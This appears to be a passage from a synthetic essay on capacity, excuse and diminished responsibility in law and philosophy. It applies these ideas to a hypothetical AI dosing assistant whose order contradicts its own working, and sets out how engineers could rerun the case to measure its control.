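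Brink and Nelkin illustrate damaged volition with Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his skull. People had described him as having an "iron will", but after the accident he had considerable difficulty acting on his own judgements about what he ought to do. An assistant that works out that it should order 24 but orders 48 seems to have a similar defect, provided that its trace reliably shows how it reached the order.

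The same division applies to the nurse. Her cognitive competence depends on whether her training enabled her to see that 48 mg was too much. Her volitional competence could be in doubt if panic had overwhelmed her. Her situational control would be poor if the ward was so short-staffed that she had only seconds for each patient. In that case the hospital's management, not a defect in her abilities, would have caused the problem.

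Brink and Nelkin also question the sharp line between excuses and exemptions. They treat an exemption as an excuse that covers many kinds of act and lasts a long time. Childhood is the standard example, and the excuse comes from the child's own capacities. Not seeing someone's toes before you tread on them is a narrow, brief excuse that comes from the situation. Some cases are mixed, such as a phobia, which affects only a few choices but may last for life. The assistant's tendency to copy old prescriptions is similar, since it affects only some records but will persist until someone removes it.

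Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, doubts that fair opportunity adds anything to competence and situational control. He may be right, but the judge's verdict would be the same either way. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, raises an objection of more practical importance, that Brink's theory fails to explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters to culpability. Suppose the hospital had taught the nurse that she never needed to check orders from the software. She had the ability and the time to check, but she seems less to blame than a nurse who knew that she should. The judge should therefore consider what she knew separately from what she was able to do.

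### Control in degrees

Nobody has complete control over what they do. *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility*, which defends fair opportunity as the standard of control, argues that responsibility requires only the capability to do the right thing for the right reasons. People have this capability to different extents.

Coates and Swenson compare Marcia with Thomas, who also breaks a promise to collect you from the airport, but does so because one of his favourite films is on television. Both have enough control for you to blame them, but Thomas deserves more blame. Coates and Swenson explain this by how different the situation would have to be for each of them to act on a sufficient reason. Thomas would have come if the television schedule had been slightly different, but it might have taken something as drastic as a fire to get Marcia to act. On their account,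 to say that keeping the promise was harder for Marcia is to say that her situation would have had to change more.

People can also differ in how well they recognise reasons. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop. Both would have refrained if they had noticed the security cameras, so they are about equally responsive to the reasons they recognise. But a 14-year-old usually has a poorer grasp of moral reasons than an adult, so Alexandra is less to blame.

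Someone with too little control to be responsible has a full excuse, while someone with enough to be responsible, but less than usual, has a partial excuse and deserves some blame, though less than a person with normal control. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility is all or nothing and only blameworthiness comes in degrees, whereas Coates and Swenson think both do. This difference is unlikely to affect a verdict on the nurse, who would have a partial excuse on either view if she had been working for sixteen hours.

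Coates and Swenson's measure of distance works less well for language models. If the order depends on a random draw, the assistant may always be one draw away from writing 24, even if the chance of that is only 10%. They could answer that a lucky draw is not a reaction to a reason, but then they need a way to tell luck from reaction. The success rate across similar cases does this better, for the reason Smith gave for rejecting single possibilities. On that measure, an assistant that gets 97% of such orders right has much more control than one that gets 10% right.

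Dana Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that even a fine-grained measure of responsiveness would miss how the difficulty of an act, and the sacrifice it requires, can affect how much blame someone deserves for not doing it. Two nurses might catch the same share of wrong orders, one easily and the other only by fighting off exhaustion. If each misses one, the exhausted nurse seems to have the better excuse. It is unclear whether anything in a language model corresponds to that struggle. The assistant may do better if it writes out a longer working, but the cost falls on whoever pays for the computing. Calling a task "difficult" for the assistant should therefore mean only that the assistant seldom succeeds at it, or succeeds only with unusual prompting.

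A high degree of control may still be too low for the task. If the hospital places 1,000 orders a day and the assistant gets 97% of them right, about 30 patients a day will receive the wrong order. The assistant may therefore have been able to get this order right and still be unfit for use unless its orders are checked.

### General and specific ability

A fluent French speaker under general anaesthetic still has the general ability to speak French, since she has not forgotten the language, but she lacks the specific ability because she can't speak while unconscious. To establish incapacity in the dosing case, the judge needs to know whether the assistant had the specific ability to order 24 mg from this record on this occasion.

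Evidence about general ability can be very misleading here. Suppose the developer tests the assistant on 10,000 orders, and in 200 of them the patient's record contains an old prescription. The assistant enters the correct dose for all of the other 9,800 orders but for only 20 of those 200. The developer could truthfully advertise 98.2% accuracy (9,820 out of 10,000), although the assistant fails on nine out of ten records like the injured patient's.

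Smith's discussion of the reckless drinker suggests a way to examine both general and specific ability. As Hieronymi explains it, he first sets aside everything that could affect what the woman believes except the relevant properties of her brain, and considers whether she would generally judge the evidence correctly. He then puts her emotions back. If she would now judge incorrectly because of, say, self-hatred that she can't acknowledge or get rid of, then the self-hatred explains her error, and he would not blame her. An engineer can do something similar by testing the assistant on records without an old prescription and then putting it back. If the assistant's success rate falls from 97% to 10%, it has the general ability, and the old prescription takes away the specific one.

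Hieronymi argues that a person can be blamed for failing to meet a demand even without the specific ability to meet it at that moment. A composer writes a hymn within the range of an average congregation but doesn't rewrite it for each singer. She thinks moral demands similarly take account of ordinary human weakness but not of what each individual can manage at a given moment. She adds that people often develop their abilities because others expect more of them than they can yet do. On her view, legitimate demands require only the general capacity to take part in relationships with others.

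This is a serious challenge to the view that every inability excuses. But we still need to establish what the assistant could do, because a repair must address whatever took away the specific ability. The challenge is also hard to extend to machines. Telling a careless nurse that her colleagues expect better may make her more careful, but the same criticism would not by itself affect the assistant's next order.

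### Programs that run correctly

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, avoids most of these questions by assuming control. He wants a definition of responsibility precise enough for AI systems to use in making their own decisions. On his scheme, an agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The agent had control over its action.
2. The action caused the outcome.
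3. The agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently.

He treats the first condition as met whenever the system's program runs correctly, and concentrates on defining the other two.

Beckers's assumption may be harmless for a route planner that compares a fixed list of routes and picks the shortest. But it is almost no help to the judge in the case of the dosing assistant, whose program runs correctly whichever dose it orders. Under this assumption, the assistant would have control whether the 48 came from a 3% chance, an old prescription or an instruction an attacker hid in the file. It would lack control only if the program malfunctioned, for example because of faulty hardware.

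Dai questions a similar argument, that a language model has the relevant control because it chooses which text to generate. Under Brink and Nelkin's scheme, a judge should check before accepting this argument whether the model can identify the right dose, whether it can then put that dose in the order, and whether anything outside the model interferes.

Beckers regards responsibility as a weaker notion that comes before blame, and he does not try to assign blame. He states explicitly that he assumes the agent has control, so it would be a mistake to use his definition to blame someone without first adding a test for control.

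One of his examples does help with the dosing case. Two assassins shoot the same victim, and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. Neither assassin could have prevented the death by holding fire, but both are clearly responsible for it. Likewise, if a second faulty program would have ordered 48 mg anyway, the assistant could not have prevented the overdose, but it might still have been able to write 24 mg. The judge should therefore consider its control over the order and over the injury separately.

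### Four verdicts

Someone who can't resist a temptation may still be able to avoid it. Brink and Nelkin take this point from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who distinguishes conquering a desire from circumventing it. An alcoholic conquers a craving by resisting it, and circumvents it by throwing out his liquor and no longer seeing his old drinking partners. An irresistible desire therefore gives him a weaker excuse if he could have planned around it.

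The equivalent for the dosing assistant would be to send the order to a pharmacist or let a calculator fill in the figure. It could have done this only if the hospital's software offered the option and the assistant could detect that it needed help. If the software lacked the option, the judge should examine why the developer and the hospital left it out.

The table lists the possible verdicts. "Could have sought help" can be true alongside either of the first two, since someone who could not get the dose right alone might still have been able to ask for help. The effect on culpability applies only to those who can be blamed, and the assistant probably cannot be.

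| Verdict | Effect on culpability | Evidence about the assistant | Evidence about the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not | Full excuse | It almost never orders the computed dose from records with the same misleading entry, even when the instructions stress the danger | She had no access to the patient's weight or the prescribed rate, and no way to get them |
| Could only with difficulty | Partial excuse | It succeeds in a minority of such cases, or only with unusually explicit prompting | She was at the end of a sixteen-hour shift, and nurses in that condition often miss such errors |
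| Could but did not | No excuse from lack of control | It orders the computed dose in nearly all such cases, including unfamiliar ones, and nothing outside it interfered with this order | She was rested, had the training and the time, and usually catches such errors |
| Could have sought help | An excuse for the error does not cover the failure to ask | It could refer orders to a pharmacist, and regularly does so in similar cases when its working and its order disagree | She had doubts about the dose, and a pharmacist was on call |

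## Judging diminished control from the facts of the case

Criminal courts have been deciding for nearly two centuries whether a defendant was unable to control an act or merely failed to. They usually have worse evidence than an engineer could collect about the dosing assistant, because they cannot rerun the argument that led to a killing a hundred times with slight variations, which is roughly what Smith's range of situations would require. Courts therefore rely on psychiatrists, witnesses and what the accused did before and after the act.

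Some legal rules are fact-bound and let a jury weigh all of this evidence, while others are status-based, such as a rule that addiction is never an excuse. Most legal tests mix the two.

### From knowledge to self-control

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot dead the British prime minister's private secretary, and a jury acquitted him because he was insane. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. Under their rules, a jury must presume that the accused was sane unless he shows that a disease of the mind left him with such a defect of reason that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong.

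The M'Naghten test covers only knowledge. A man who fires at his neighbour because he mistakes him for a wolf may have a defence under it, but a man who knows that he is shooting his neighbour and that it is wrong does not, even if he cannot stop himself. If the 24 mg figure in the dosing assistant's trace counted as knowledge of the right dose, the assistant would have no defence under the test either, however little control it had over the order.

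In the 1920s a committee under Lord Atkin proposed to fill this gap. According to Radzinowicz and Turner, it recommended that a person should not be responsible for an act if mental disease had left him with, in substance, no power to resist the impulse to commit it. England did not adopt the proposal, but some American courts accepted a defence of irresistible impulse. A few of them asked whether the accused would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow. This test identifies people who have lost control completely, but it works poorly for everyone else. A policeman is an unusually strong incentive, so the test has the same weakness as inferring that Marcia, who was depressed, could have kept her promise because a fire would have got her off the couch.

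In section 2 of the *Homicide Act 1957*, Parliament instead created diminished responsibility, a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter. Scottish judges had developed the idea to spare some killers the death penalty, and it now spares defendants the mandatory life sentence for murder. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation paper on reforming English law, gives avoiding that sentence as the main reason for having partial defences. For other crimes, judges can take reduced culpability into account when sentencing.

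Three years after the Act, an appeal court had to decide whether the new defence covered a failure of self-control. Byrne, a sexual psychopath, had strangled and mutilated a young woman, and his lawyers argued that he could not resist his violent impulses. The trial judge had in effect told the jury that the defence did not cover this. In *Regina v Byrne*, Lord Parker (1960) held that the judge was wrong, because an abnormality of mind could affect a person's will power as well as his perception and judgement.

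Lord Parker also admitted that the step from "he did not resist his impulse" to "he could not resist his impulse" was "incapable of scientific proof", and that no one could measure how hard an abnormal person found it to control himself. He concluded that juries should decide the matter in a broad, common-sense way. They could consider what the accused had said and done as well as the medical evidence, and could disagree with the doctors.

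### Diminished responsibility since 2009

Under the 1957 wording, the jury had to decide whether the abnormality had "substantially impaired" the killer's "mental responsibility". As Lord Hughes (2016), in *R v Golds*, explains, this was a single broad question, partly about what the accused was able to do and partly about how much he deserved blame. Parliament rewrote the section in 2009, and juries now usually have four narrower questions to answer:

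1. Did the accused have an abnormality of mental functioning?
2. Did it arise from a recognised medical condition?
3. Did it substantially impair his ability to understand the nature of his conduct, to form a rational judgement or to exercise self-control?
4. Did it cause the killing, or contribute significantly to it?

The defence has to prove its case on all four questions. The first compares the accused with ordinary people. The second is the status-based part of the test, since only people with a diagnosis can meet it. The Law Commission wanted to include "developmental immaturity" too, but Parliament left it out. A boy therefore cannot use the defence on the basis of immaturity, even if it weakens his self-control as much as a qualifying illness would.

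The third question depends on the facts of the case and separates abilities that the old wording combined. Understanding and judgement correspond roughly to Brink and Nelkin's cognitive competence, and self-control to their volitional competence. The accused needs to show impairment of only one of these abilities. The fourth question prevents the accused from relying on a condition that had nothing to do with the killing.

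Mark Golds's case depended on the meaning of the word "substantially". He had attacked his partner at home in front of her young children, inflicting some 22 knife wounds. Two psychiatrists agreed that he had an abnormality arising from a medical condition but disagreed about which condition. The trial judge refused to define "substantially" for the jury, who convicted Golds of murder. On appeal, his lawyers argued that any impairment that was more than trivial should be enough.

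The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument. Hughes noted that "substantial" can mean either "having some substance" or "important or weighty", as in a substantial meal. Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses the first sense to define disability. Hughes held that section 2 uses the second, because reducing murder to manslaughter matters a great deal to the public and to those close to the victim, and requires a weighty reason. Judges should normally leave the word undefined, but if a jury might misunderstand it, they should explain that an impairment that is more than trivial is not necessarily substantial.

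So the threshold depends partly on the consequences of crossing it, and the same should be true for AI systems. Suppose an old prescription in the record lowers the dosing assistant's success rate from 97% to 90%. That drop is enough reason for the hospital to restrict the assistant, but it would be odd to conclude that the assistant had been unable to write 24 mg.

The earlier cases that Hughes reviews show how imprecise the expert evidence can be. Simcox, who had a paranoid personality, went looking for his third wife with a rifle and shot her sister. About four psychiatrists agreed that his self-control was impaired, but none would call the impairment substantial. They described it only as "moderate", or said he found it "harder" than other people to control himself. Ramchurn, who was depressed, killed his wife's lover. He had equipped himself with a rope, and he set up a false alibi afterwards.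 One doctor thought his responsibility was substantially impaired in the "tumultuous final moments". The other thought the effect was more than trivial but not substantial, and the jury convicted him of murder.

Planning of this kind is good evidence that someone could still reason about means and consequences, but weaker evidence that he could control himself, since a person may plan carefully to do something he feels driven to do. Clinicians therefore also interview the accused, study his medical history and ask people who knew him whether his behaviour had changed. All of this evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from the accused, who has a strong interest in the result.

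English law may change again, because the Law Commission provisionally proposes that a person who intended to kill but proves a partial defence should receive a verdict of "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter. It will examine the elements of the defences in a later paper and, according to Rozenberg's *Murder, she wrote*, expects to make final recommendations in 2028. In 2013 it published proposals for a full defence for people who lacked a relevant capacity because of a medical condition, but it did not continue the work. *Counsel*'s *Readjusting the boundaries* explains that the lack of capacity would have had to be total. Together with section 2, these proposals would have matched two of the verdicts available for the nurse, a full excuse for someone who could not avoid the harm and a partial one for someone who could avoid it only with difficulty.

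### The American retreat

For a time, American federal courts allowed a broader defence than England did. By the 1970s many of them used a test from the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws drafted by legal scholars. Under this test, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Insanity Prior Law* reproduces, a person was not responsible if mental disease left him without substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform to the law. The second part is known as the volitional test. Unlike diminished responsibility, it was a complete defence and applied to any crime.

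In 1982 a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan the year before. According to Psychiatric News, his lawyers had argued that he acted on an "irresistible impulse". In a statement on the insanity defence that December, the American Psychiatric Association (1983) compared the line between an irresistible impulse and an impulse not resisted to the line between twilight and dusk.

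A federal appeals court relied on this statement when it abandoned the volitional test in April 1984. Robert Lyons had become addicted to narcotics that doctors prescribed for several painful conditions, and prosecutors charged him with obtaining more by fraud. He wanted experts to testify that the addiction had affected his brain and left him unable to obey the law. In *United States v. Lyons*, Judge Gee (1984) held for the majority that addiction alone is never a mental disease for legal purposes, although brain damage or psychosis caused by drugs may be. The majority also removed the volitional test for all defendants.

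Gee argued that until science improved, courts should treat every criminal impulse as resistible. He wrote that most psychiatrists believed they had no accurate way to measure self-control, and that experts who testified about it would confuse juries and help defendants who were faking. He also thought that most psychotic people who failed a test of control would fail a test of understanding anyway. Under the rules of the time, prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused could have controlled himself, which Gee thought almost impossible.

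Gee's main authorities were not fully independent of each other. Besides the psychiatrists' statement, he relied heavily on an article by the law professor Richard Bonnie, who, according to PsychiatryOnline, had helped write the statement.

Congress made the same change for all federal courts that October. Under the new test, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Insanity*, a "severe" mental disease or defect must have left the accused unable to appreciate the nature or wrongfulness of his acts. Congress added "severe" to exclude conditions such as an immature personality or a pattern of antisocial behaviour.

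The American Psychiatric Association's position has since become more open. Its *Position Statement on the Insanity Defense* (2019) favours no particular test, as long as the test allows for the effects of serious mental disorders. It also states that these disorders can substantially impair a person's capacity to inhibit unlawful behaviour. That is compatible with the 1982 statement, since a capacity can be impaired even if nobody can measure it well.

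Lord Parker and Judge Gee agreed that science could not prove whether Byrne was able to resist, but they drew opposite conclusions. Parker thought a jury would have to judge as best it could, while Gee thought no jury should try. They disagreed about what to do when a difference matters morally but the evidence for it is poor. Neither showed that being unable to resist is the same as failing to resist.

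### Categories or facts

The best argument for judging by category is that it treats people predictably. Gee warned that if juries decided each case on uncertain science, they would favour "the most convincing advocate". Two defendants with the same condition could then receive different verdicts because one had hired a better expert. A simple rule is also easier to apply, and nobody can get around it by faking diminished control.

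A case Hughes discusses supports the worry about consistency. A man named Brown, who was going through a bitter divorce, dug a grave in Windsor Great Park, brought a hammer to his wife's house and beat her to death. He had an adjustment disorder, a recognised condition caused by stress. The judge wrongly told the jury that any impairment beyond a minimal one was enough, and they convicted Brown of manslaughter. With the correct direction, they might have convicted him of murder on the same evidence. At sentencing, the judge decided that Brown's responsibility had still been substantial and gave him 24 years.

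The argument for judging by the facts is that a category treats different people as though they were the same. Dissenting in *Lyons* (1984), Judge Rubin argued that if some people cannot control their conduct, as the majority accepted, a rule that ignores this is certain to punish some of them for what they could not avoid. Courts must still decide whether the accused was to blame, even when experts cannot help. Juries already have to infer unobservable facts about the mind, such as whether someone acted knowingly or under duress.

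Rubin also thought the majority had exaggerated the danger of abuse. In a Wyoming study, college students, legislators, police officers and others estimated that between 13% and 57% of criminal defendants pleaded insanity. The true figure was 0.47%, and only one of the 102 defendants who made the plea succeeded. These figures cover all insanity pleas in one state, so they don't measure how well juries judged self-control. But they make it hard to believe that many guilty people were escaping punishment this way.

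Predictable rules can also treat similar cases unequally. A Scottish court held in 2001 that psychopathic personality disorder could not support a plea of diminished responsibility, and a 2010 statute removed that exclusion. Two killers with the same disorder and the same loss of self-control could therefore have received different verdicts because of when they killed.

Gee himself gave a good argument against relying on categories, though he used it to keep evidence of addiction out of court. Combat veterans are more likely than other people to have lost a leg, but a court that needs to know whether a particular man has lost one should look at his legs, not his service record. Similarly, language models are known for producing false statements, but if an engineer can test the dosing assistant itself, that is weak evidence about why it ordered 48 mg.

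Excusing every developer because "these systems are unpredictable" would protect one who tested nothing as well as one who tested carefully. A rule that a machine always controls what its program does would be just as crude. Rules that treat all AI systems alike are more useful for decisions made in advance. A regulator can reasonably require a pharmacist to check every order from every language model, because it has to protect patients before anyone knows which systems are reliable. Once a harm has occurred and good evidence is available, a judge has much less reason to rely on such a rule.

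### Evidence from addiction and tics

Gee thought that addicts exercise "an element of reasoned choice" when they buy drugs. Researchers can test this by offering addicts an alternative to the drug. Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and his colleagues ran experiments in which regular cocaine users chose between a measured dose of the drug and a small reward such as $5. Hart has argued from such work that people with addictions keep more control than the public thinks.

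*Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of Medial Prefrontal and Cingulate Cortices Reduces Cocaine Self-Administration*, a pilot study of a possible treatment, describes a typical session. Each volunteer first receives a free 12 mg dose of smoked cocaine, so that he knows what the drug option is. He then chooses nine times between another 12 mg dose and $5. To get his choice, he has to press the space bar repeatedly, and the number of presses required rises during the session.

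Cocaine users appear to have some control over whether they take the drug, because the alternatives on offer affect their choices. The review *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* reports that how often users choose cocaine over money depends on the size of the dose. They won't work or pay for a dose they expect to be worth less. Their behaviour changes when their reasons do, so it is reactive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

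The results don't show that the same people could easily give up cocaine. A volunteer in a laboratory has just had a free dose, is under a doctor's supervision and knows that the session will end. Refusing 12 mg there is different from refusing a larger amount at home, alone, every day for a year. The results are good evidence of a general ability to choose otherwise, but much weaker evidence of the specific ability to do so on a particular night.

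Animal experiments also suggest that control can fail when the drug is strong enough. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an early study in which rhesus monkeys had to choose between cocaine injections and their only source of food. For eight days they chose cocaine almost every time, although they lost 6% to 10% of their body weight. In later experiments that varied the dose, monkeys chose cocaine more often as the dose rose. So a choice can respond to the alternatives over most of the range of doses and still go almost entirely one way at the highest doses. A judge assessing one drug purchase has to find out where in that range the buyer was.

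Tics, the sudden movements or sounds typical of Tourette syndrome, are a less clear case of incapacity than they first seem. *Patterns and Predictors of Tic Suppressibility in Youth With Tic Disorders* describes them as "unvoluntary" rather than involuntary, because people can hold them back. Most patients feel an unpleasant urge before a tic, and the tic relieves it for a while.

Researchers measure the ability to suppress tics by seating a child in front of a machine and telling him that it detects them. An experimenter actually counts the tics, often through a one-way mirror. The child may tic freely in some periods, but in others the researchers ask him to hold the tics back, and the machine gives him a token he can exchange for money whenever he goes ten seconds without a tic. *Why Tic Severity Changes from Then to Now* reports a pooled analysis of nine such studies. With rewards, 90%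 of participants suppressed their tics at least a little, about 70% cut them by at least half, and about 20% cut them by at least 90%.

Children don't seem to need years of practice to suppress their tics. *The New Tics study* tested 21 children whose tics had begun about three and a half months earlier on average. More than half suppressed them when asked, and all but three did so when they earned a reward for each tic-free interval. A teacher who had seen these children only in the classroom might have underestimated their control.

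Suppressing tics may also be uncomfortable. The review *Premonitory urge in tic disorders* describes a study of 45 children and adolescents who reported stronger urges while holding tics back than while ticcing freely, although results across studies are mixed. *Software for web-based tic suppression training* notes that some patients find suppression difficult or frustrating. It also reports that rewarded suppression does not cause a rebound, at least for periods of up to 30 or 40 minutes, which is much shorter than a school day.

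A boy who can cut his tics by half might have been able to suppress almost any one of them, but not all of them, a difference that the word "could" tends to hide. It would be unfair to demand that he never tic in class, though it might be fair to ask him to suppress his tics during a two-minute recording. If the dosing assistant's errors are random, it too might have been able to avoid almost any one of them but not all, so a hospital that required an error-free record would be relying on something the assistant could not do.

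### A brain tumour and Morse's objection

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had begun collecting pornography and making sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He did not remember any abnormal sexual urges from most of his life. Doctors found an egg-sized tumour in his right orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the forehead. According to the University of Virginia's summary of the case, this region helps with judgement, impulse control and social behaviour. The behaviour stopped when surgeons removed the tumour. It later returned, and a scan showed that the tumour had grown back. After a second operation, the behaviour stopped again.

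This is only one patient, and most people with such tumours don't behave this way. Patrick Kelly, a neurosurgeon, told CBS News that he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic but had never seen one make someone a paedophile. Still, the behaviour came and went with the tumour twice, so coincidence is unlikely. Many people conclude that the tumour excuses what he did.

The legal scholar Stephen Morse thinks this conclusion rests on what he calls the "fundamental psycholegal error", the belief that finding a cause for behaviour excuses it. All behaviour has causes, so if having a cause were an excuse, nobody would ever be to blame. The law excuses people because they could not reason properly or were under compulsion, and a brain scan is relevant only as evidence of that.

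On this view, the tumour alone doesn't establish whether the man's control was reduced, because it may have given him a new desire without making him less able to resist it. In that case, the law would expect him not to act on the desire, as it expects of any other man with a sexual interest in children. Burns and Swerdlow reported that he tried to hide his behaviour because he knew others would find it unacceptable. So he understood that it was wrong, and he could restrain himself at least when he risked discovery.

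Morse is right that a cause is not an excuse, but it can be very good evidence for one. The man seems to have behaved normally for decades before the tumour. If the tumour damaged a region that people need for impulse control, the change in his behaviour is some evidence that his control had weakened, and his recovery after surgery is further evidence. The comparison is also better than those courts usually have, because it compares the man with himself. It would be stronger if someone had measured his self-control in other matters before and after the operation. If the damage had also made him impulsive about food, money and anger, that would suggest a loss of control, whereas a change only in sexual interest would suggest a new desire.

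A second reply concerns the man's values rather than his ability to resist. If the behaviour depended on a tumour that surgeons could remove, it may reveal little about those values. The acts would then be less attributable to him, in the sense used earlier, even if he could have resisted. That might make resentment less fitting, but it would not show that he was unable to resist.

English law already requires more than proof that the defendant's condition caused the killing. The Law Commission once considered dropping the word "substantially" from section 2 and asking only about causation, but it kept both requirements. Hughes uses the Brown case to explain the difference. The jury must have accepted that Brown's adjustment disorder was a significant cause of the killing, but that did not settle whether it had substantially impaired his self-control.

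The point matters even more for AI systems, because every output of a language model, right or wrong, has a complete computational cause. Suppose an engineer finds that the old prescription for 48 mg caused the dosing assistant's error. The hospital then knows what to fix. To find out whether the assistant lacked control, the engineer also has to measure how often it gets the dose right when such an entry is present. If it still succeeds 95% of the time, the entry caused the error but did not remove the assistant's ability to get the dose right.

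### Questions to ask about an AI system

Most of the legal method carries over if the judge drops the parts that concern guilt and keeps the parts that concern ability:

1. **Which ability did this output require?** The 2009 wording of section 2 separates understanding, judgement and self-control. For the assistant, the steps are finding the right figures, calculating the dose and putting the result in the order. A correct trace suggests that the last step failed.
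2. **Is there evidence of a defect apart from the harm?** The Model Penal Code excluded any abnormality that showed itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Otherwise a man's crimes would prove an illness that then excused them. Likewise, "it ordered the wrong dose because it is prone to ordering wrong doses" explains nothing. A tendency to copy old figures that also appears in harmless tasks would be independent evidence.
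3. **How far did the defect reduce the ability?** In some of the English cases, psychiatrists could offer nothing more precise than "moderate" or "to some extent". An engineer can give success rates with and without the old prescription, but someone still has to decide how large a drop is weighty enough for the decision at hand.
4. **Did the defect contribute to this output?** Rubin cites an appeal by Torniero, whose lawyers wanted to argue that compulsive gambling had made him unable to refrain from transporting stolen jewellery. The court held that a compulsion to gamble was not in itself relevant to a crime other than gambling. A weakness in reading handwritten notes would be just as irrelevant if the injured patient's record was typed.
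5. **Do stronger reasons or clearer instructions change the result?** Rewards brought out an ability in the children with tics that ordinary observation missed. An explicit instruction to compare the order with the working might do the same for the assistant. If so, the ability was present, and the judge should ask why nobody gave the instruction.
6. **Did someone bring the defect about, or leave it in place?** In English and Scottish law, getting drunk voluntarily cannot by itself establish diminished responsibility. The assistant did not choose its own settings, but if the hospital had turned up the randomness of its outputs, the loss of control would lead back to the hospital by tracing.

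A judge can ask these questions about the nurse as well, but different evidence is available about the assistant. An engineer can copy the assistant and rerun it on the same record, and on variants of that record, as many times as the budget allows. Parker and Gee both assumed that nobody could observe the difference between an impulse that someone could not resist and one that he did not resist. For a language model, repeated runs can partly reveal that difference if the developer has kept the version and settings that produced the order. That removes much of Gee's reason for giving up on the question, but a judge still has to decide how much control is enough.

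Doctors share a list of recognised conditions and a rough idea of how a healthy person functions, and section 2 relies on both. AI systems have no such standard, so the dosing assistant cannot be compared with a healthy language model. A term such as "hallucination", which engineers use for a model's false statements, describes a kind of output, whereas a diagnosis is meant to identify an underlying condition.

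The developer's specification is a poor baseline because it describes what the assistant is supposed to do, and a company can promise more than its product can deliver. A better baseline comes from comparing one individual's behaviour with and without the suspected cause, which is what made the tumour case informative. Testing the assistant with and without the old prescription gives the judge a baseline that does not depend on what is normal for machines.

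## Testing the system's control by its behaviour

Engineers can measure the dosing assistant's control over the order in four steps:

1. Preserve the exact version of the assistant and everything it received before it wrote the order.
2. Run the unchanged case many times and count the wrong orders.
3. Change one condition, run the case again as many times, and recount.
4. Compare the rates.

### Preserving the case

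The hospital should secure the evidence quickly, because companies routinely delete it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic stores inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers have agreements that it store none. To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs the exact version of the model and of the software around it, everything the model received and wrote, the state of any tools it used, and the runtime settings. These settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model's tokens are chosen, and the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random draws.

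In the dosing case, the engineers need the patient's record as it was when the nurse made the request. By the time anyone investigates, staff will probably have added a note about the overdose, and an assistant that reads the note may behave differently.

The engineers also have to disconnect the assistant from the ward, since a rerun that reached the real prescribing software could order another 48 mg. They need a stand-in that replies as the real software would. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had the same problem when they reran coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. They used a language model to imitate the tools, and asked another model to pick the real session from a pair. At first it picked the imitation in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model had access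 to resources such as the original session and the code as it stood at the time.

### Rerunning the case and changing one condition

If the engineers reuse the original seed and settings, they may get the original order back, which is a useful check on the reconstruction. To find out how often the assistant makes the error, they then have to vary the seed. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives the example of software that takes its seed from the time it runs. A single rerun of such software could produce a different answer merely because it happened later. Comparing rates over many runs avoids this problem.

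For a similar reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one reasoning trace isn't enough to tell what caused a model's decision. They keep a trace up to a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest 100 times, and see how the decisions vary. To find the step where the dosing error arises, the engineers could keep the original working, which gives 24 mg, and repeatedly regenerate only the order. If most of the new orders say 48 mg, the assistant fails when it carries the figure over into the order. If nearly all of them say 24 mg, the original order was a rare result of random sampling.

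In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the condition that changes a model's output. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program, and in 26 of 30 runs it misstated the range of numbers that one function returns. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". With the inputs renamed "a" and "b" and the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had apparently caused it. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost roughly $1 to $2, so a developer would have little reason to skip one because of the expense.

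Any edit to a prompt (the text that the model receives) changes the wording as well as the condition of interest, and models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased part of the question, the model changed its answer to 14.1%, so the first result alone does not show gender bias. They recommend comparing every edit with a neutral edit of about the same size. The engineers should therefore also test a neutral rewording of the dosing prompt. If that alone changes the count by ten, a change of ten after a warning is no evidence that the warning worked.

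### The dosing case in figures

Suppose the engineers run five versions of the case 200 times each. In the version with different numbers, the patient weighs 70 kg and the prescribed rate is 0.5 mg per kilogram, so the right dose is 35 mg. In the version with a check, the software returns the draft order to the assistant, which can compare the draft with its working before sending it.

| Version of the case | Wrong orders out of 200 | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
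|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 180 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| Prompt tells it to write 24 | 170 | 85% | 79.4% to 89.3% |
| Prompt states the danger to the patient | 172 | 86% | 80.5% to 90.1% |
| It can check the order before sending | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Different numbers | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

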